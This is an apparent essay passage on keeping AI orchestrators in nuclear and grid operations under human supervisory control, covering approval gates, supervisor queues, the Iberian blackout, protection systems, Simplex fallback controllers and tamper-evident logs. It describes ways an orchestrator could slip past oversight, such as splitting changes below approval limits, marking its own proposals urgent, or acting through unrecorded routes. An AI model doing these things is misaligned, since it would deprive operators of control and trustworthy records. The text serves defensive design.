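An action's risks are not always obvious from the action itself. In an example from CNSC, ONR and NRC, an AI system studies maintenance data from a nuclear plant's turbine and looks for tasks that staff could do less often. The turbine is not a reactor safety system, but poorer maintenance could make it trip needlessly, which can in turn trip the reactor. Each of these trips places a demand on the reactor's safety systems, which nuclear engineers try not to use unnecessarily. An owner who classified actions only by the equipment they touch would miss this risk, so the classification has to follow an action's effects at least as far as the next safety system.

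Small actions can also add up. Suppose an orchestrator needs approval only to change a generator's output by more than 5 megawatts. It could make twelve 5-megawatt increases in an hour and raise output by 60 megawatts without approval. The owner can prevent this by applying the limit to the total change since a person last approved the output. The second increase would then need approval.

A running total is harder to keep when the actions are of different kinds. Bengio and colleagues quote a warning from OpenAI that incidents may result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls", without any single failure. The supervisor would need to see what state the grid will be in after all the actions already approved, as well as what the next action will do.

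### Time available and time required

Nuclear engineers had to decide which tasks they could safely leave to people long before AI orchestrators existed. A plant's safety analysis may rely on an operator to start a pump by hand if an automatic system fails, which engineers call "crediting" the manual action. Under NRC review guidance (2016), the plant's owner is expected to compare the time available with the time required. The time available is how long the crew has before the action would come too late. The time required covers everything they must do first, including acknowledging the alarm, diagnosing the problem, choosing a procedure, talking to colleagues and walking to the equipment.

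The crew also needs a margin for mistakes. The NRC accepts a margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible error. If an action takes 12 minutes and recovering from the worst such error would take another 6, the crew needs more than 18 minutes. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, reviewers look more closely and expect the owner to check its estimate by at least two methods.

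Crews then carry out the action on a full simulator of the plant. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time, with the margin added, must fit within the time available. If crews cannot meet both limits, the owner should change the design and consider automation, according to the guidance.

An industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, has a similar purpose. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, one edition set the minimum times that a plant's design had to allow before the analysis could credit an operator's action. It also gave designers criteria for deciding whether an operator could perform a task or an automatic system had to. The NRC cautions that the standard's times may not be accurate for digital controls because engineers validated them on analogue ones. For actions during a fire, other NRC guidance calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry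 out as much of the real task as possible.

The NRC (2024) accepts either an automatic or a manual backup for failures of digital protection equipment, provided the backup works "within an acceptable timeframe", so its approach does not assume that machines are better.

Owners could test approval gates in much the same way. The time required would include the orchestrator's analysis, the wait for the supervisor's attention, the review, and the switching. They would need to run the test with ordinary shifts during normal work, since a supervisor with nothing else to do will answer much faster than one who is also handling alarms. The slowest crew would have to meet the deadline, not just the average one, because an urgent proposal could come during any crew's shift.

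### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

A grid can leave people much less time to act than the 30 minutes at which the NRC starts to look closely. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find the causes. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years.

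The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage rises when a grid has too much reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. To lower the voltage, operators can connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and are unrelated to nuclear reactors. Spanish operators connect and disconnect them by hand.

The timeline below combines the findings in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with the control-room account in Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Red Eléctrica runs Spain's transmission grid, so it has an interest in having its decisions judged favorably. The last column is an inference from the timings.

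| Time | What happened | Could a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators connected more lines, cut exports to France and disconnected shunt reactors | Yes |
| 12:16–12:22 | The swings returned, and operators took more of the same measures | Yes |
| 12:22–12:32 | Voltage rose but stayed within limits. Operators began reconnecting shunt reactors and ordered a gas plant to start | Yes |
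| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Voltage climbed quickly | Only on an action already prepared |
| 12:32:57–12:33:18 | Three rounds of disconnections removed about 2,000 megawatts of generation | No |
| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | The two countries fell out of step with the rest of Europe and their grids collapsed | No |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first large disconnection. Each disconnection removed generators that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more generators. Nobody could have read and approved a proposal between disconnections, the last two of which came about a second apart. Automatic defences against a shortage of generation acted, but they were not designed for a cascade caused by high voltage.

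In the half-hour before, by contrast, operators had time to make decisions, and their measures against the swings worked. But cutting exports raised the voltage by leaving the lines more lightly loaded, and connecting extra lines raised it too. Disconnecting shunt reactors was also reasonable, because the voltage had been low during the swings. Each step was sensible, but together they left the grid less able to cope when the voltage began to climb. An approval gate that displayed one action at a time would not have exposed this combined effect.

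Some decisions came too late for the equipment to respond. The gas plant that Red Eléctrica chose, in southern Spain, needed an hour and a half to start and was due at 14:00. Ten-second approval by a supervisor of an orchestrator's request for that plant would have made no difference. An orchestrator might have proposed the plant earlier, perhaps after the first swings at 12:03, but the plant would still have been an hour late.

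At 12:32, about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E found that manual switching was too slow for operators to connect the rest in time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. That does not show that connecting the remaining reactors would have been enough.

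Slow switching was only part of the problem. Bialek (2026), in slides for a talk at Cambridge, stresses that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. According to pv magazine, the panel also found that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. A display of that gap might have let them act sooner by hand.

Trade reports differ on what the panel wants done. According to Power Magazine, grid operators should switch shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious recommendation to analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. One reason for caution is that voltage moved by as much as 30 kilovolts during the swings, and a simple automatic switch might have connected and disconnected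 the same reactor repeatedly. Bialek notes that transformers that adjust voltage automatically have built-in delays to avoid unnecessary operation, and those delays contributed to the slow response that day.

### A queue at the supervisor's desk

Even when each decision is easy, proposals can arrive faster than one person can review them. Suppose a supervisor takes 90 seconds on average to review a proposal, and so can handle 40 an hour. The simplest model of such a queue assumes that proposals arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that one person takes the proposals in order. If λ is the number arriving per hour and μ is the number the supervisor can review per hour, the mean wait before a review starts, in hours, is:

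λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

At 30 proposals an hour, this is 30 / (40 × 10), or 0.075 hours, which is 4.5 minutes. The wait grows much faster than the workload:

| Proposals per hour | Share of the supervisor's time spent reviewing | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 28.5 minutes |
| 40 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

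A supervisor who receives 36 proposals an hour is busy 90% of the time and has few gaps in which to catch up when random arrivals cluster. Some proposals also wait much longer than the average. At 30 an hour, about one in seven waits more than ten minutes.

These figures are illustrative and depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the mean waits would be half as long. In a real disturbance, waits would probably be longer, because one fault can set off many proposals at once while the supervisor has other work to do.

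The Spanish timeline shows how a proposed action can become wrong while it awaits approval. Suppose an orchestrator had proposed disconnecting a shunt reactor at 12:16, when the voltage was low. After a 4.5-minute wait and a 90-second review, the approval would have come at 12:22, when the voltage was rising and operators had begun to reconnect shunt reactors. The supervisor would have approved the opposite of what the grid needed, unless the display had updated or the proposal had expired.

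At 36 proposals an hour, adding a second supervisor with the same skills and authority would cut the mean wait from 13.5 minutes to about 23 seconds, though the two would need to know which of them has authority over each action. If a single supervisor instead halved the time spent on each review, the wait would fall to about 37 seconds. Supervisors therefore have a strong incentive to skim, which risks letting a bad proposal through, and a busy supervisor may drift into careless approval without choosing to.

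Reviewing urgent proposals first shortens their wait. If 6 of the 36 are urgent and the supervisor always takes them next, they wait about 1.6 minutes on average, while the others wait nearly 16. But whoever labels a proposal urgent then has some control over what the supervisor reviews first. People should write the rules for that label, and conventional software should apply them, so that the orchestrator cannot move its own proposals to the front.

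### When waiting is dangerous

A critic could accept all this and still argue that approval gates are the wrong design for a grid, because waiting for a person to respond is safe only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. In Spain at 12:32, leaving the grid alone for one more minute was itself risky.

The objection is right about some actions, which can be identified with the nuclear test of time available against time required. If a crew cannot reliably approve an action before its deadline, the owner should assign it to conventional automation, as is already done with automatic emergency systems for the fastest dangers. For actions that do require approval, the owner has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. The orchestrator might alert a second supervisor or hand the equipment to an ordinary controller. It should not treat silence as consent, because supervisors would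 then have only a limited time to veto an action, which could go ahead without their approval.

The approval gate also delays only the orchestrator. A supervisor who sees the voltage climbing can connect a shunt reactor through the ordinary controls without waiting for a proposal. Owners would lose this advantage if they routed every command through the orchestrator to keep the records tidy.

An owner can use a pre-approved envelope, in which the supervisor authorises certain actions ahead of time, within stated limits. This is a middle option between approving each action and handing the task over. For example, until 14:00 the software may connect any of three named shunt reactors if the voltage stays above 415 kilovolts for 20 seconds, but may not disconnect them. CNSC, ONR and NRC similarly recommend that conventional systems limit an AI system's inputs and outputs. If every output within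 the permitted range is safe, the plant's safety depends less on the AI.

Whether an envelope is compatible with supervisory primacy depends on how much choice it leaves to the software. In the shunt-reactor example, the supervisor has approved particular actions under particular conditions in advance. An instruction to "keep the voltage in range by whatever switching is necessary" would let the orchestrator choose consequential actions that nobody had approved. A useful check is whether an ordinary controller could carry out the instruction. If it could, the owner may not need AI for the task, and the three regulators favour the simplest technology that will do the job.

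Batch approval works better for tasks that are not urgent. A supervisor who reviews forty maintenance postponements together, sorted by location, is more likely to notice them building up at one substation than a supervisor who approves each one separately. The risk is that the supervisor approves a bad item along with the rest. The software can reduce this risk by presenting anything irreversible or unusual separately.

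The most ambitious option is graduated autonomy, in which the orchestrator needs fewer approvals as its record improves. In their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues observe that people cannot approve every step when agents carry out long sequences of actions. They recommend human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. Approval requirements can be relaxed for agents that demonstrate reliability, making autonomy "earned rather than granted by default".

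This is reasonable for frequent, reversible actions, where mistakes soon become visible and do little harm. For serious actions, a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an orchestrator makes 3,000 similar proposals without an error, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is no more than about one in 1,000. Supporting a claim of one in a million, the rate Bye mentions for nuclear process control, would take about three million error-free proposals, or more than eleven years at 30 proposals an hour, day and night.

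Those proposals would also have to resemble the ones that matter. Correct voltage adjustments on a thousand calm afternoons are little evidence of how an orchestrator would respond to the swings of 28 April. The count also applies only to the system that made the proposals. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that earlier confirmation of performance can quickly become obsolete when an AI system changes in response to new data. If the owner replaces the language model after six months, the new model has no record and should start with the approvals that the old one needed on its first day.

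## Protection systems that outrank both AI and operator

Some dangers at a nuclear plant develop too fast for anyone to approve a response, so the plant's protection system acts automatically. If the reactor's power or the coolant's pressure crosses a set limit, the system drops the control rods into the core. Supervisory primacy ranks the human supervisor above the AI orchestrator, but not above the protection system. American rules let operators start a protective action whenever they judge it necessary, but make it harder for them to prevent one or cut it short.

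### Starting and finishing a protective action

The general design criteria for water-cooled reactors, in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, set the basic requirements. Criterion 20 requires the protection system to start automatically in foreseeable disturbances and accidents. Criterion 21 requires that no single failure disable it. A plant might therefore have four pressure sensors and shut down when any two cross the limit, so that one faulty sensor can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause a needless one.

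IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, adds the detail. NRC regulations make the 1991 edition binding on designs and plants whose developers have applied since May 1999. Many older plants may use either that edition or a predecessor. The NRC (2025) has proposed adopting the 2018 edition.

IEEE 603 requires that operators be able to start protective actions by hand. Under an older NRC guide, a manual start should do everything the automatic one does, including starting supporting equipment and positioning valves in the right order. The switches should be within easy reach in the control room, and the manual and automatic paths should share as little equipment as possible. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) adds that a computer failure should not prevent a manual start. An operator who thinks an orchestrator is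 mishandling the reactor can therefore shut the reactor down without relying on the orchestrator.

Once a protective action begins, IEEE 603 requires it to continue to completion. NRC reviewers look for "seal-in" features, which hold a command in place after the signal that triggered it has gone. Suppose low pressure starts the emergency cooling pumps, then the pressure recovers for a few seconds as water flows in. Without seal-in, the pumps might stop while the leak continued. An operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal. Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, recounts that engineers balloting on the 1980 edition questioned whether it ruled out automatic termination, and that changes to the wording followed.

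The standard still allows deliberate intervention while the action is under way. A crew can usually stop an emergency pump deliberately, even though a brief change in a reading cannot stop it.

Operators can also block some protective functions in advance. During start-up, for instance, pressure is low, so a low-pressure shutdown would prevent the reactor from starting. IEEE 603 requires such an operating bypass to end automatically once conditions no longer justify it, and under the NRC guidance the operator "shall have no role in such removal". Only qualified plant staff should have access to other bypasses, and they need the control-room operator's permission. An orchestrator should have no access to either kind of bypass.

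### Keeping control failures out of protection

Criterion 24 separates protection from control. If any single component of a control system fails, the plant must still have a protection system that meets all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. An orchestrator that operates rods, pumps or valves belongs on the control side. It may read the protection system's measurements, but it must not be able to change that system's limits or hold back a shutdown.

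NRC reviewers assume that equipment that does not meet safety-grade standards will work or fail, whichever would hamper the safety system. An owner therefore could not count on an orchestrator to lower the power before an emergency, but would have to consider that it might keep a pump running when that made matters worse.

Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls reactivity, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. In a conventional plant, separate controllers handle the rods, the feedwater and the turbine, so engineers can often analyse their malfunctions one at a time. An orchestrator connected to all three could withdraw rods and send colder water towards the core as part of the same faulty plan. Under the prudent reading of the criterion, this is a single malfunction, and the owner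 would have to analyse such combinations or restrict the orchestrator to fewer systems.

### Diversity against shared flaws

Separation from control does not help if the protection system's own channels share a flaw. Four identical computers guard against the breakdown of one, but a mistake in their common program could disable all four, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Criterion 22 requires designers to use diverse components or operating principles, as far as practical, to prevent loss of protection. A plant with a digital shutdown system might add an analogue one that measures a different quantity.

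The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) explains that the agency's policy on digital equipment now accepts some measures other than diversity and gives more weight to estimates of risk. An owner may argue that a common-cause failure would have minor consequences or is very unlikely, and NRC staff judge these arguments case by case. This flexibility is reasonable for well-understood equipment, since a second system adds complexity and can itself cause needless shutdowns. For AI, an owner would struggle to argue that such a failure is very unlikely, because that requires evidence of how often the AI fails.

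AI also creates new sources of shared failure. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that several reactors might use the same AI system and so share its faults. Having a second copy of a language model check the first copy's plans adds little diversity, because both may make the same mistake. Models from different companies may also share errors if they were trained on similar text.

The design criteria may soon be less binding. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would explicitly allow deviations from them without exemptions. Patel (2026) reported on the proposal in early July 2026 in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. It was still not final in late October, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed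 under the same executive order.

The proposal would remove one formal obstacle for developers who want to connect AI more closely to protection equipment, though it would not abolish separation or diversity. The quality of the NRC's review of each design would then matter more.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Unlimited human authority over a plant would let operators cancel any protective action they thought mistaken. Operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania did roughly this on 28 March 1979.

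The reactor had shut down automatically after losing its normal supply of feedwater. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open and let coolant escape. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. Less than three minutes later, the operators shut off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from another. The reactor eventually lost so much water that about half of its core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages.

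The operators knew that the pressure was low and that the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, was high. They had been trained not to fill that tank completely, so the high level seemed a good reason to cut the flow of injected water. They did not know that steam forming elsewhere in the system had made the level misleading. No instrument showed the water level in the core. A control panel light suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the injected water before recognising the problem, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

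At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the crew had disabled several protections before the accident of 26 April 1986. They were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power cooling pumps. They had disconnected the emergency cooling system and blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped. The reactor's power had fallen far below the level planned for the test, and the operators had withdrawn most of the control rods to raise it.

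They knew all this, but they did not know how unstable the reactor had become. The control panel did not continuously display the shutdown capacity still in the core, measured in rods, and the crew had not learned how much this figure mattered for safety. They also did not know that the rods' design could raise the power in the lower part of the core during the first seconds of a shutdown, an effect engineers had observed at another Soviet-built plant in 1983. When the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded within seconds.

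Chernobyl is weaker evidence against disabling protections than it seems. An international advisory group initially put most of the blame on the operators, but in 1992 it gave much more weight to the reactor's design. It found that disconnecting the emergency cooling had not contributed to the accident, and that operating procedures allowed the crew to block the turbines' automatic shutdown signal at such low power. A shutdown triggered by that signal when the test began, 36 seconds before the crew pressed the emergency button, would have inserted the same flawed control rods.

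Three Mile Island is a clearer case against unlimited human authority than Chernobyl, because the automatic system was responding correctly and the crew stopped it. Chernobyl shows that a protection system should outrank the crew only if its action reliably makes the plant safer.

### When people have to rescue the plant

The opposite danger is that a protection system may be ineffective in a situation its designers did not foresee. Bye argues that some design assumptions will always fail and that people must therefore remain involved in safety-related operations around the clock. Bye cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of neglecting people's role. Software on those aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and the pilots could not regain control. A nuclear protection system that depended on one sensor would violate Criterion 21.

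People rescued the Fukushima Daini plant in Japan after the tsunami of March 2011. Flooding had disabled the normal means of removing heat from three of its four reactors. About 200 workers laid roughly nine kilometres of heavy cable, largely by hand, to reconnect pumps to working power supplies, along a route that no automatic system could have improvised. All four reactors reached a stable shutdown, and no fuel melted.

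Staff at Fukushima Daini restored cooling after the plant's equipment could no longer provide it. At Three Mile Island, the crew reduced cooling that was already working. These cases suggest that people should have wide freedom to add protection but much less freedom to remove it. A few examples cannot establish whether people help more often than they harm, especially since investigators study accidents far more closely than quiet recoveries. The rule does not depend on the answer, because a needless protective action usually does less harm than a missing one.

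The rule should allow exceptions, because emergency cooling cannot run forever and too much water can also damage equipment. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told owners of similar reactors to keep the injection running until certain conditions held, such as coolant at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. The crew could still stop the pumps, but only after checking for the problem the operators had missed in 1979. The provision that lets a senior operator approve an emergency departure from the technical specifications covers situations that have no written conditions.

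### Confining an orchestrator

Below the protection system, a plant needs other barriers so that an orchestrator's mistakes don't routinely end in an emergency shutdown. The simplest is a limit on the orchestrator's outputs, as CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend. If an orchestrator may change a pump's speed by only 2% at a time, within a range that engineers have shown to be safe, the limiter stops a nonsensical request for full speed. It is hard to show that every permitted output is safe in every state of the plant, both alone and in combination with the others.

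The NRC draft accepts a hardware device that carries data in only one direction as a way to block unauthorised electronic access to safety equipment. With this device, the orchestrator can read temperatures from the protection system but cannot send anything back. The data diode at Purdue's reactor works similarly. The orchestrator's commands to ordinary equipment go through a separate interface with its own limits.

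A one-way link does not stop bad advice from reaching people. If an orchestrator wrongly reports that a shutdown sensor is faulty, a technician may bypass a working sensor. The plant should require an independent measurement before anyone acts on such a report.

A third barrier is a simple controller that takes over when the plant approaches a limit. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this approach in the 1990s under the name Simplex. A complicated controller runs the equipment most of the time, while simpler software, which engineers can verify much more thoroughly, watches the measurements and takes control before the complicated one can do harm. The takeover has to happen early enough:

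takeover point = limit − (fastest rise × response time) − overshoot − measurement error

Suppose a coolant temperature must stay below 320°C and the orchestrator can raise it by at most 0.5°C per second. The simple controller needs 10 seconds to stop a rise, during which the temperature can climb 5°C. It may climb another 3°C afterward, and the sensor may read 2°C too low. The controller must therefore take over at 320 − 5 − 3 − 2, or 310°C. If the orchestrator could raise the temperature twice as fast, the takeover point would fall to 305°C. Tighter limits on the orchestrator's outputs therefore let it operate closer to the plant's limits.

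The supervisor should find out why the simple controller took over before deciding when the orchestrator resumes control. If the simple controller returned control as soon as the temperature fell to 309°C, the orchestrator might immediately repeat its mistake.

### Why safety depends on the surrounding equipment

Engineers surround the AI with simpler equipment partly because they cannot measure its reliability well enough. CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote in 2024 that there was still no way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety.

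Failure rates are also hard to establish for conventional software, because its failures come from design errors, not random wear. The NRC does not approve any safety system on the basis of a numerical reliability target alone. With conventional software, however, reviewers can trace each requirement through the code and check that the timing is known in advance. The agency's draft guidance on IEEE 603 calls for safety systems to be predictable and repeatable, so that the same inputs under the same conditions always produce the same outputs. A trained model that no longer changes might meet that test even if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

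Bye's contrast between 94% accuracy and failure rates near one in a million suggests how reliable the other equipment must be. For example, an orchestrator might make a dangerous mistake in 6% of its uses, and a protection system might fail to respond to one in 60,000 of those mistakes. If the two failures are independent, harm would follow in one use in a million.

But suppose 1% of the orchestrator's mistakes also disable the protection system, perhaps by corrupting data that both use. About one use in 1,700 would then lead to harm. Raising the orchestrator's accuracy to 99% would reduce this only to about one in 10,000, while removing the shared failures would return it to one in a million. These figures are illustrative, since many wrong answers are harmless, but they show why keeping the protection system separate from the orchestrator can matter more than using a better model.

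Bye cites a proposal in which R. Winther asks whether AI can be used safely even if the AI itself is not safe. Bye cautiously answers yes, if the AI is confined and the safety claim rests on traditional systems running alongside it. The owner must then show that those systems work when the AI behaves as badly as its connections allow.

### Functional-safety standards for other energy plants

Gas-fired power stations, refineries and chemical plants have similar rules under different names. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. If a burner's flame goes out, for example, a safety system shuts the fuel valves before unburned gas can build up and explode. The standards assign each such function a safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that a plant rarely needs, the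 levels are:

| Level | Average chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Limiting a protection system to one failure in 60,000 demands would require SIL 4, which process plants rarely attempt. Owners therefore can't rely on one very good safety system to compensate for a poor orchestrator. They also have to make dangerous requests rare, for example with bounded outputs and a simple backup controller.

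IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction an owner can claim for an ordinary control system to a factor of ten, unless the system itself meets the standard. The same limit would apply to an orchestrator on the control side, however well it had performed. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 or above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, classifies AI by its use and by how well existing methods can assure it. The uses range from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that cannot affect one because the two are sufficiently separate. The AI itself may fit existing safety standards, fit them only with additional methods, or be beyond what known methods can assure. A large language model used in a safety function would probably belong in the last group. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC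 TS 22440, to set requirements based on this report.

Flores Montano accepts a similar division. In the preprint, SIL-rated functions remain the "deterministic safety floor", and supervisory primacy governs decisions above it, such as whether to start a machine at all. Flores Montano acknowledges that nobody has validated this combination against the safety case for a SIL-rated system. Still, it is the right order of authority, and it shows that supervisory primacy does not require operators to control everything.

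### When an emergency halt is not safe

MILO's emergency reflex, which can halt equipment before a human knows of the problem, fits that order less well. Flores Montano argues that it preserves human authority because the action is logged, bounded and reversible by a resume command.

Reactor protection systems act before telling the operator because waiting would defeat their purpose, so acting first is not in itself a fault. The approval condition of supervisory primacy has to make an exception for such actions, as it does when a crew cannot reliably approve an action before its deadline. What the automatic action halts matters more than whether the operator is told first.

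Stopping the orchestrator is usually safe if the ordinary controllers keep running. Stopping a reactor's chain reaction is usually safe too, but the fuel keeps producing heat. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 180 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 megawatts a day later. An automatic shutdown that also stopped the cooling pumps could turn a minor fault into a serious accident.

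Under NRC guidance on IEEE 603, if the equipment that shuts down the reactor fails, the failure should normally cause a shutdown. For many functions that operate emergency equipment, however, the safe response to a failure is to leave the equipment as it is, so a running pump should keep running.

On a grid, stopping equipment can spread a disturbance, as disconnections did in the Iberian blackout. A protection system that shut down a power station whenever its voltage was abnormal might protect the station but help bring down the grid.

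The resume command is a weak safeguard in such cases because it cannot undo a power cut. A large reactor may also need a day or more to return to power after an emergency shutdown, partly because xenon, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel. NRC guidance says that a safety computer restarting after a power loss should not automatically move equipment out of its safe state. The operator should control that change, so MILO's resume command should likewise come from the supervisor, not the orchestrator.

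The reflex may also fail at the same moment as the orchestrator it is meant to stop. Flores Montano sends its halt command through the same channel as every other command, and the software must log each command before delivering it, so a frozen channel or a log that cannot accept an entry may block the halt. A plant can use such a reflex as an early response, but separate equipment should still perform any halt that safety depends on. Engineers should define the safe state for each piece of equipment before they connect it.

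## Records of decisions, and safeguards against removing approval

An approval gate protects a plant only while it is in place, and the owner can prove it stayed in place only with records that nobody could have altered. Protecting the gate and the records matters most after an accident, when people with access to the software or the log may have reasons to change them.

### Recording a command before sending it

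An audit record should show what the orchestrator proposed, who authorised it, what information they had, and what happened next. For the first breaker in Thursday's line outage, it would include the proposed step, the power flows on the supervisor's screen, the version of the model, the supervisor's decision, and the breaker's position afterwards. Kang and colleagues would also record the policies in force at the time. Investigators need them because an unapproved action breaks the rules only if it was on the list of consequential actions that day.

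Flores Montano has MILO record each command before sending it, so a crash cannot leave a breaker open with no record of why. A crash may instead leave a record of a command that MILO never sent, which is easier to resolve. The drawback is that a full disk stops the orchestrator from acting, which is tolerable as long as people can still use the ordinary controls.

The record also needs evidence of who made the decision. If the orchestrator writes "approved by the shift supervisor", a software fault or an intruder could write the same words. In a stronger design, the supervisor approves with a smart card, which uses a secret key to sign the exact command. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but the orchestrator cannot produce the signature itself. The signature still does not show who was holding the card or whether they read the plan.

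### Linking the records

Someone with access to the log could still edit an old entry. Linking the records makes such edits visible. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and with a good one nobody can in practice find another text with the same fingerprint. Each fingerprint in the log covers both the new record and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, h(i) is its fingerprint, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log contains three records:

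| Record | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| r(1) | 09:00: orchestrator proposes opening breaker 12 | h(1) = H(h(0), r(1)) |
| r(2) | 09:02: supervisor refuses | h(2) = H(h(1), r(2)) |
| r(3) | 09:03: orchestrator sends the command anyway | h(3) = H(h(2), r(3)) |

If someone changes "refuses" to "approves" in the second record after an accident, an auditor who recalculates h(2) will get a different value from the one in the log. If the forger has also replaced h(2), the logged h(3) will no longer match, because the orchestrator calculated it from the original h(2).

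The forger could recalculate h(3) too. A computer can do this quickly even for millions of records, so linking alone stops only a careless forger. Linking also doesn't reveal that the third record has been deleted, because the first two still form a valid chain. Someone who has kept a copy of the original h(3) where the forger can't alter it can detect both forgeries.

Flores Montano treats a log that programs can only add to as the minimum, and requires three more measures at high-consequence sites. The software must sign and link the records. One service must write the log and another must keep it, with different parts of the organisation in charge of each. Finally, every record must go in near-real time to storage that allows writing only once, under separate administrators. These measures address different threats:

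| What could go wrong | Measure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A crash wipes out the last moments | Recording before sending | Nobody knows whether the equipment moved |
| Someone edits an old record | Linked records | The forger recalculates every later fingerprint |
| Someone recalculates the chain | Signed records | The forger has stolen the signing key |
| The orchestrator's administrator rewrites the log | Separate custody | The administrator and the custodian work together |
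| The custodian or malicious software alters the stored log | Write-once copies elsewhere | The change happens before copying |

If copies of the records go to the outside store every five seconds, an intruder who controls the orchestrator's computer has up to five seconds to falsify a record before it is copied. The orchestrator could wait for the store to confirm that it has recorded each consequential command before sending that command, but a broken link to the store would then stop the orchestrator's work.

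None of these measures reveals an action that the orchestrator never recorded, perhaps because it had a second route to the breaker. Many breakers have a mechanical counter that advances each time they operate, so an auditor can look for unrecorded actions by comparing the counter with the log.

The order of records in one log is also weak evidence of the order of events across a grid. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had to piece together data from many recorders, and the joint task force recommended synchronising the recorders' clocks.

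Records may also need to outlast the products that store them. Flores Montano mentions Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database as one way to build the chain, but did not benchmark it. Amazon ended support for that service in July 2025, about six years after its general release. Reactors can run for 60 years or more, so their owners need records in a format that people can still check after the supplier stops supporting the product.

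### What a log can restore after a crash

Flores Montano claims that if the program stops after sending a command but before the command is executed, "replay reconstructs exact state". Suppose the orchestrator records an approved command to open a breaker, and its computer loses power a tenth of a second later. The log would be the same whether the command never left the computer, reached the breaker and opened it, or reached the breaker but the breaker jammed.

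Replaying the log can restore the orchestrator's information and plan, as long as the software reuses the model's recorded answers. If the software asks a language model the same questions again, it may get a different plan. Replay cannot restore the position of the breaker in either case, so the claim is true at most of the software, not of the plant.

Better logging would not solve this. The difficulty is an example of the two generals' problem in computer science, in which no fixed number of confirmations can make both ends certain that they agree if messages can go missing. The orchestrator therefore has to check the equipment before it continues. A switch on the mechanism shows the breaker's position, and a separate instrument measures the current in the line. If the two disagree, a person should investigate. At Three Mile Island, the valve light misled the crew because it showed the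 command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

Commands should also be safe to repeat. A second copy of "open breaker 12" does nothing if the breaker is already open, but a second copy of "reverse the position of breaker 12" would undo the first. For the same reason, "set output to 60 megawatts" is better than "raise output by 5 megawatts".

A command that is safe to repeat immediately may be dangerous to repeat ten minutes later. While the orchestrator restarts, the supervisor might close breaker 12 by hand to restore someone's supply, and a repeated "open" command would undo that decision. Engineers can give every command a unique number and an expiry time, so the breaker's control interface rejects duplicate and expired commands. After a restart, the orchestrator should show the supervisor its unfinished commands alongside the current breaker positions, and ask for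 new approval if anything has changed.

### A setting or a signed program

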